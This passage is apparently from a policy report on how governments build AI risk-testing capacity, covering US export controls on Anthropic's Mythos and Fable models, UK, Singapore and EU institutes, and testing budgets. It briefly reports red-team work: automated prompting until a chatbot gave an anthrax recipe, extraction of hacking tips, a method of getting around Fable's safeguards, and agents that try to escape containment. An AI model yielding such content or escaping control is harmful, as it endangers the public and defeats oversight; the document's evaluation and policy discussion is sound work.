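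The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said the agencies had met their deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or on 13 October, when Conner asked which models the framework covered and who had access to it (2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

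Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking benchmark would help developers train for it and might help attackers. But the government could publish the threshold and keep the test secret. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have for decades included published limits, such as encryption key length or computer hardware performance, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Writing an equivalent limit for AI models would be the kind of measurement problem NIST was founded to solve. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a smaller job for NIST, publishing the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

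The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. It warns that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the period is too short. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking needs.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

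Section 3(c) of the order applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) preserves any authority that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those authorities ten days after Trump signed the order.

On 12 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against cyber misuse. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard based on a copy of the letter. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

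Lutnick relied on export law. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will use them.

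Both grounds were open to challenge. Commerce had earlier extended controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had also said, in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, that using software remotely without receiving the technology or source code is not an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks it. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas Lutnick's requirement covered foreigners of every nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

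On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence, after deciding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Four days later Commerce lifted the export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

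### What part test results played

Accounts of the evidence behind the letter differ. Reddie writes that the process began when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on a researcher's finding that someone could get around Fable's safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, would not confirm Jassy's involvement when he testified to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for that assessment.

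Kessler's testimony is the best evidence that test results played a part, but he did not identify a test or a result. Transformer's judgement that the centre's evaluations had little influence could also be correct, since officials can have a test report and still decide for other reasons. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a single-source account that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

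Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the developer's side. In the weeks before launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Afterwards, the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had an interest in saying so, but its claim could be tested by giving several models the same code and comparing what they find.

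In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision and asked whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard. Testing many products under the same conditions is the central skill of commercial measurement. Such testing could have shown whether Lutnick was right to single out Anthropic's model, but it couldn't have given him the power to restrict one.

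Export law is also poorly suited to some catastrophic risks. It governs who receives a technology, so it offers little protection against an American who misuses a model or a model that escapes its developer's control inside the United States.

Even so, the letter to Anthropic gave other developers reason to expect a similar one if they refuse early access, although the early access framework is formally voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though no public order required it. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

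### How a certificate gains legal force

Conformity assessment is a more orderly way to give testing laboratories legal authority. A government decides which laboratories it trusts, then forbids people to sell or use a product unless one of those laboratories has approved it. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the standard American example.

William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who wanted to know which electrical products were likely to start fires. UL had no legal authority. Manufacturers sought its approval because insurers and buyers valued it, and some cities later required UL-approved equipment.

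National legal force came from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which gave the Labor Department power over conditions at work and, for two years, let it adopt existing consensus standards without the usual rulemaking. Under the department's current rules, 29 CFR 1910.303 allows most electrical equipment in workplaces only if it is approved, which normally means that a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" has certified it. To be recognised under 29 CFR 1910.7, a laboratory must show that it can do the tests, inspect factories where necessary to check that later products match the tested one, and be independent of the manufacturers and of the employers who use the equipment. The duty to use approved equipment falls on employers, but manufacturers get their products tested so that employers can install them.

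UL had existed for 76 years when Congress passed the act. Its commercial work made the legal duty much easier to impose, because the standards and laboratories already existed, but it did not produce that duty. This supports a modest form of the option version, in which commercial measurement can shorten the time between a legislature's decision to act and a rule people can follow.

Two conditions made this possible, and AI testing meets neither well. UL could write down what a safe switch must withstand, and a switch made next year would behave like the one UL tested. Nobody has a comparable standard for whether a model could help cause an epidemic, and a developer can change a model's abilities after the test with further training or better tools. A law that required certification too early could give legal force to a checklist that missed the hazard, as happened with California's voting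 machines.

### Bills and voluntary audits

Transformer describes two federal proposals, as they stood in the summer of 2026, that would strengthen the US centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June, would write the centre's existing role into law, making the centre harder for an administration to close. The bill would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST or receive further powers, but it would not let the centre demand a model or block one.

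The draft Great American AI Act comes closer to the UL route. Representative Jay Obernolte, who also signed the letter to Lutnick, wrote it with Representative Lori Trahan. The draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it within Commerce, and the centre would license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to have a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Because a developer could still release a model after a bad audit, whereas an employer can't use a switch that failed its test, the draft takes the first step of the UL route and only part of the second.

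Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced the draft by then. It had lost the support of most Democrats because of a provision overriding state laws, and the two legislators were trying to pass parts of it separately.

States can follow the same route. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol in a public registry. A registry helps people find auditors and complain about bad ones, but it has little effect unless another law requires audits. Illinois SB 315 covers audits themselves. Requiring audits goes further than a registry, but the developer still decides whether to release a model unless the law also sets a consequence for a bad report.

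The White House has chosen audits without legal force. In an accord of 29 September, six companies each agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a review by an independent committee of the board, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

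The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. A company that advertised an independent audit it never had could face the same kind of inquiry. Any penalty would be for the false statement about safety, not for releasing a dangerous model.

### Where the authority came from

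Governments have mostly used or proposed powers from outside measurement law, but nearly all of these powers depend on someone who can measure AI systems.

| Power | Legal source | What measurement could add |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring a licence for foreign access to a model | Export control law | Evidence of danger and a comparison with other models |
| Early access under the executive order | The president's control of agencies, with export law in the background | The benchmark and threshold, which the order assigns to security agencies |
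| Demanding documents about a company's claims | Consumer protection law | A check on whether the claims are true |
| Barring unapproved equipment from workplaces | Workplace safety law | Test standards and laboratories |
| Requiring a licensed AI auditor | A new statute, if Congress passes one | Audit methods and a way to judge auditors |

On this evidence, commercial AI measurement does not build the legal authority to test for catastrophic risk. NIST's statutes still gave it no power over developers after decades of commercial measurement, and when the government wanted to restrict a model in 2026, it used an export law. The draft Great American AI Act comes closest to an exception, because it would build new powers on the centre's existing expertise, but it would take the centre out of NIST to do so.

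Keeping the centre in Commerce may still have one advantage: the department also contains the bureau that controls exports, so a single secretary can order a test and act on the result. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, which has more national security experience, but that would separate the testers from the only power officials have so far used to restrict a frontier model. Congress could make better use of the present arrangement by requiring a written assessment from the centre before Commerce restricts a model, and a comparison with similar models soon afterwards.

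## Staff, budgets and starting points compared across countries

The United States put its risk testers inside a measurement agency from the start, so its record can't show how they would have done outside one. The UK instead began with frontier risk and created a new body to study it. Singapore began with voluntary tests that companies ran on their own products, and the European Union began with safety rules for products on sale.

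### The UK began with risk

The UK government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* set its focus as the most advanced AI, so that the country was "not caught off guard". In February 2025, four months before the American institute became CAISI, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised a focus on weapons, cyberattack and crime, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. The minister responsible said the institute's work would not change.

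The British institute did well under a security label, not a commercial one. But its government supported it, so its success is weak evidence about which label would better protect a team from a hostile government.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who came from industry, academic and non-profit laboratories. It lists former team leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford among its senior scientists, and an interim director from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, ran it until 2026. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by the Indian Express, also mentions weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. Neither account mentions anyone from the country's measurement laboratories. Yet the government spends about twice as much on its National Measurement System (£130 million in 2025/26) as on AISI (£66 million),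 according to DSIT (2025). Ministers could have built on the measurement skills in that programme but chose to start again.

AISI had tested more than 30 models by 2026 (DSIT, 2026). The New York Times watched AISI's red team send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for anthrax. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. When Anthropic announced Mythos, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later. AISI has also tested people, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AI systems helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of reach.

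The British case is some evidence against the option version of the claim, which values an existing agency for the time it saves. Britain and the United States both launched their institutes in November 2023, and the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together about a year later. The American institute could draw on NIST's payroll, buildings and industry contacts, but it had no visible lead. However, the British had set up a taskforce some months earlier, with £100 million to spend. A government with that much money can quickly hire people and rent computers, while a poorer one might gain more from an existing agency.

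In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). So commercial measurement may come to benefit from risk testing, as it did when CAISI used AISI's harness to compare products.

Ministers are also giving risk work to other bodies. The same Budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), and £100 million for an AI biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the public money. AISI doesn't run it, but a laboratory that relies on two developers for most of its resources would be poorly placed to criticise either.

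### Singapore began with product governance

Singapore is closer to a fair test of the claim, because its government worked on voluntary product testing first. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a framework and set of software tools that companies could use to check their own AI systems against principles such as fairness, robustness and explainability. They could then show customers the results. The first tools could test prediction systems, such as those that score loan applications, but not chatbots. In 2024 the government launched a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, which combined benchmarks with red teaming for language models.

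In the same year, Singapore's government needed a safety institute and gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, a research centre that already studied trustworthy technology. This was layering, as in the United States. The government had something to build on, but the scientists who took on the new role came from a university, not from the team behind AI Verify.

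In 2025 the international network of institutes ran a joint test of AI agents, with staff from several countries' institutes doing the testing. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cyberattack. Singapore's part was closer to commercial measurement, because a bank would want to know about fraud and leaks before giving an agent access to its accounts.

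The path-dependence objection predicts this division of work, but it may also have been a sensible choice. Singapore has about six million people, and a small institute can contribute more by covering a subject that larger ones neglect. It is hard to find a test for weapons or loss of control that grew out of AI Verify. Four years is a short time, though, and the institute has existed for only about half of it.

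### The European Union wrote two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act treats a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, much like a lift or a medical device. The maker must show the product meets the requirements before selling it, and for many systems it does the assessment itself. This part of the act creates work for certifiers but doesn't require them to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

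Separate articles cover general-purpose models, including those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The European Commission's AI Office can then act in several ways:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from the developer.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can require access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work.
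- Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for instance for refusing access.

The Commission has formal enforcement powers, which the US centre lacks. These powers began only in August 2026, so there is little record of how the Commission uses them.

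Commercial measurement deserves some credit for this authority. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the act was a product law with no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one after ChatGPT made such models famous, during negotiations that ended in December 2023. They could act quickly because they already had an AI bill, staff who understood it and a timetable for passing it. But they had to write the power to test models separately from the conformity rules, and they would have needed the same political agreement to pass it in a separate bill.

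The AI Office did not have enough specialists to use these powers alone. In 2025 it published a tender worth about €9 million for contractors to help with subjects including chemical and biological risks, cyberattack and loss of control. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for private auditors, who could subcontract or form consortia when one organisation lacks the expertise. Contractors can start sooner than new civil servants. But the office also needs staff who can tell when a contractor's test is bad, or it could become as dependent on its contractors as NIST once was on the NSA's cryptographers.

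### A network renamed for measurement

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also makes a commercial argument that public trust in AI is vital to adoption and new jobs.

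The renaming followed a meeting on automated evaluations that CAISI hosted in San Diego. NIST reported that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmarks. The group met again in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Singapore's institute hosts the resulting guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

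The new name is more likely to affect what the network's members discuss than what they test. The UK became the network's coordinator at the same time as the name changed, and AISI continued to test models for cyberattack and biological risks. Automated benchmarks are a natural shared subject for institutes with different tasks and levels of security clearance. Kenya can use a shared method for calculating uncertainty, but it is unlikely to receive the classified details of another country's weapons-related tests. The network can therefore spread the general part of risk testing widely, while the specialised part stays with a few governments.

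### What a benchmarking team already knows

The table covers a hypothetical team that has spent five years comparing commercial language models and now has to test them for catastrophic risk. It divides the new job into eight skills. The judgements are based on the tests described earlier, because nobody has measured how quickly such a team retrains.

| Skill | What the team already has | What it still needs |
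|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Nearly everything | Practice with rare successes and long runs of failures |
| Harness engineering | Most of it | Safe handling of attack tools and complete logs of runs that last for days |
| Task design | Clear scoring rules and ways to keep answers secret | Knowledge of which steps in an attack are difficult |
| Elicitation | Some skill with prompts | Weeks of work on one model, including further training |
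| Threat modelling | Almost nothing | An account of who might cause harm, with what resources, and what stops them now |
| Weapons expertise with clearance | Nothing | Biologists, chemists and others who may see classified material |
| Human trials | Recruitment and random assignment, if it has run productivity studies | Suitable laboratories and safe substitutes for dangerous work |
| Isolation | Basic sandboxes | Containment for agents that try to get out, and protection against theft of the model |

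The team could start useful work on cyberattacks fairly soon because it could reuse much of its programming work. It would make much less progress in biology, where someone else would have to decide which laboratory task was a good stand-in for making a weapon.

Threat modelling may be the easiest gap to overlook, because a team can produce scores without it. For example, a team could correctly report that a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions, with the right confidence interval, without knowing whether the 20% it missed includes the step that would stop an attacker.

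A memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, suggests how large the gap is. It proposes a much larger US centre with 25–35% of its staff in security operations, which cover red teaming, misuse, weapons assessment and the centre's own security. Product testers would be poorly prepared for most of that work. Another 40–60% would do technical research, but this includes alignment and interpretability (the study of how models work inside) as well as evaluations. So even on generous assumptions, at least a quarter of the posts would need people with a different background.

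### Where the American specialists came from

The US centre's first appointments fit this division of skills. Elham Tabassi, its first chief technology officer, had worked at NIST for more than two decades, much of that time on fingerprints and other biometrics. She had also led NIST's voluntary framework for AI risk. The centre therefore drew one of its most senior officials from NIST's older measurement work, but it has taken no named employee from NIST's newer AI programmes.

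Paul Christiano left OpenAI to found a non-profit research centre, whose evaluation team became METR, and later joined the US centre as head of AI safety. Collin Burns, who directed the US centre for four days in 2026, had worked at Anthropic.

Tabassi's career is evidence for the by-product version, since she had learned, at public expense, to test commercial technology. But the government still recruited from AI laboratories for expertise in dangerous models. Her case alone doesn't show how much she had to learn, or how many others could make the same move.

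Competition for those recruits makes them expensive. IFP bases its costs on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and thinks senior researchers and team leaders would need more. A measurement agency with special hiring powers can help recruit them, whatever it measures. A long history of ranking products does not by itself make a government job more attractive to someone who works on elicitation at a leading developer.

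### What a full testing centre would cost

The $15 million a year in IFP's 2026 cost model consists of $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the government's technology modernisation fund. IFP compares this with two larger versions of the centre.

| | Limited centre | Fully equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $26 million | $84 million |
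| Risk tests | Core tests for weapons, cyberattack and hidden backdoors | A wider set of tests, run more often |
| Standards and industry | Baseline standards, with limited outside engagement | Large teams for international standards and work with companies |

When IFP reduced the budget, it kept the main risk tests and made the heaviest cuts to outreach, standards and secondary tasks. Neither budget includes many staff for general capability tests. A legislature that paid only for commercial measurement would fund much of what IFP considered least urgent.

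Under IFP's budget, the equipped centre would spend $24.6 million on developing tests and standards, $13.7 million on monitoring and running the tests, $10.2 million on sharing results and working with companies, and $3.5 million on bringing experts into government. These come to $52 million, and support staff, overheads, contractors and computing account for the rest of the $84 million. IFP expects partners such as the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security to help with tests that need weapons expertise, so the $84 million doesn't cover everything the government would spend.

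Two of IFP's assumptions may be too optimistic. First, IFP expects a finished test to last many years before it needs major changes, which would free engineers for other work. AISI's longest hacking tasks stopped measuring the limits of the best models much sooner. A centre needs harder tasks to measure how far a model has passed a danger level.

Second, the model sets the computing budget at 8% of spending on staff and overheads, or a little under $6 million for the equipped centre. Showing that an AI model rarely succeeds at a long cyber task could take 10 billion tokens, as calculated earlier. At an invented price of $2 per million tokens, that would cost $20,000 per task, or $1 million for 50 tasks. The whole computing budget would cover tests of five or six AI models a year, with nothing left for other subjects. Developers may provide free access, but that would make the centre more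 dependent on them. AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

FAS estimated in 2025 that its proposed centre would need $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. It wanted a secure facility, cut off from outside networks, where the centre could run a model from its weights without a foreign government stealing them. The hardware would be modest, since other researchers have suggested that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough. Protecting it would be harder, because FAS thought no existing data centre or AI laboratory was secure enough. IFP's model doesn't budget separately for such a building, which helps to explain the difference. A product-testing programme would have no reason to pay for one, because its customers use models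 that are already on sale.

IFP notes that NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion and that its leaders can move roughly 70% of it between priorities. The present centre would need another $69 million to be equipped, which is about 9% of that flexible part. Years of appropriations for measurement have therefore left a budget that a determined director could partly redirect to risk testing without waiting for Congress. A director who preferred commercial work could also move the money back.

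The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in 2027, including a $16 million increase for rapid tests of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. It therefore justified the request more by security and competition with China than by help for industry. According to Transformer, a House bill would authorise only $20 million because of a limit on new spending. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. If lawmakers now find security at least as persuasive as commerce, advocates have less reason to present risk testing as a by-product of other work.

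### Why comparisons with the UK disagree

Published comparisons of the two countries' institutes give very different impressions of how far the American one is behind.

| Source | UK figure | US figure | UK funding as a multiple of US funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Annual budget | About $15 million | Almost 6 |
| Mint's *AI oversight* | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year | About 9 |
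| FAS | Annual budget | $10 million in mid-2025 | About 10 |
| The Indian Express | £360 million in total | About $10 million this year | About 48, if a reader divides them |

At the exchange rate in the Indian Express article, £66 million is about $88 million. The ratio is six or nine depending mostly on whether the writer counts the American loan. The fourth ratio compares several years of British funding with one year of American funding, so it isn't a valid comparison. Mint also reports that AISI received £240 million in 2025, but DSIT's plan spreads that sum over the four years to March 2030, at £60 million a year.

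IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its centre if it spent the same share of its total government budget as the UK does. Comparing budget shares is a fair way to measure political priority but a poor guide to need, because a country with five times the population doesn't have to run each test five times.

The ratios will soon change again. The extra £120 million for AISI has no stated period. Spread over four years, it would raise the annual budget to £90 million (about $120 million), more than four times what the White House requested for 2027. AISI also has priority access to national computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, which its £66 million budget doesn't reflect.

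Staff numbers are also inconsistent. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, while the New York Times gives roughly 100 employees in total. The Cooperative AI Foundation says AISI grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years. Some of these figures probably include policy and operations staff and others don't, so Transformer's statement that AISI has more than three times the American centre's staff is only a rough guide.

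### Wealth, politics and where the developers are

A larger sample would help to separate the effect of the starting point from other factors. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Having a dedicated AI safety body evidently doesn't guarantee much capacity to test. However, the assessment used public information, so it would miss a secret testing team, and it didn't compare countries by whether they had begun with commercial measurement or risk.

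Wealth explains part of the pattern, but not the most striking difference, which is that the United States spends less on its centre than the UK despite being far richer. A budget the size of AISI's would be a much larger commitment for Kenya or Singapore, and general measurement may be the only kind of testing they can afford to do well.

Political will is a more serious problem for the comparison because it may have caused both the starting point and the result. Rishi Sunak's government was worried about frontier AI, so it started with risk testing and funded it generously. The same leaders might have produced a good risk tester inside a measurement agency. Support for AISI has since survived a change of party and another change of prime minister. In July 2026 a minister said that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported. The next month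 AISI got a director who had helped set it up (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). The US centre, by contrast, spent the summer without a full-time director.

Where developers are based also affects how governments get access to their models. Most leading developers are American, so US officials can call the executives directly and may feel less need for their own testers' opinion. The UK has Google DeepMind in London but can't compel any developer to hand over a model. AISI therefore has to give companies a reason to cooperate, and its staff can find weaknesses that the companies missed. The EU has few frontier developers but a large market, which makes a legal demand for access credible. Singapore has neither a leading developer nor a large market, so a voluntary programme that companies find useful may have been its only realistic way to begin.
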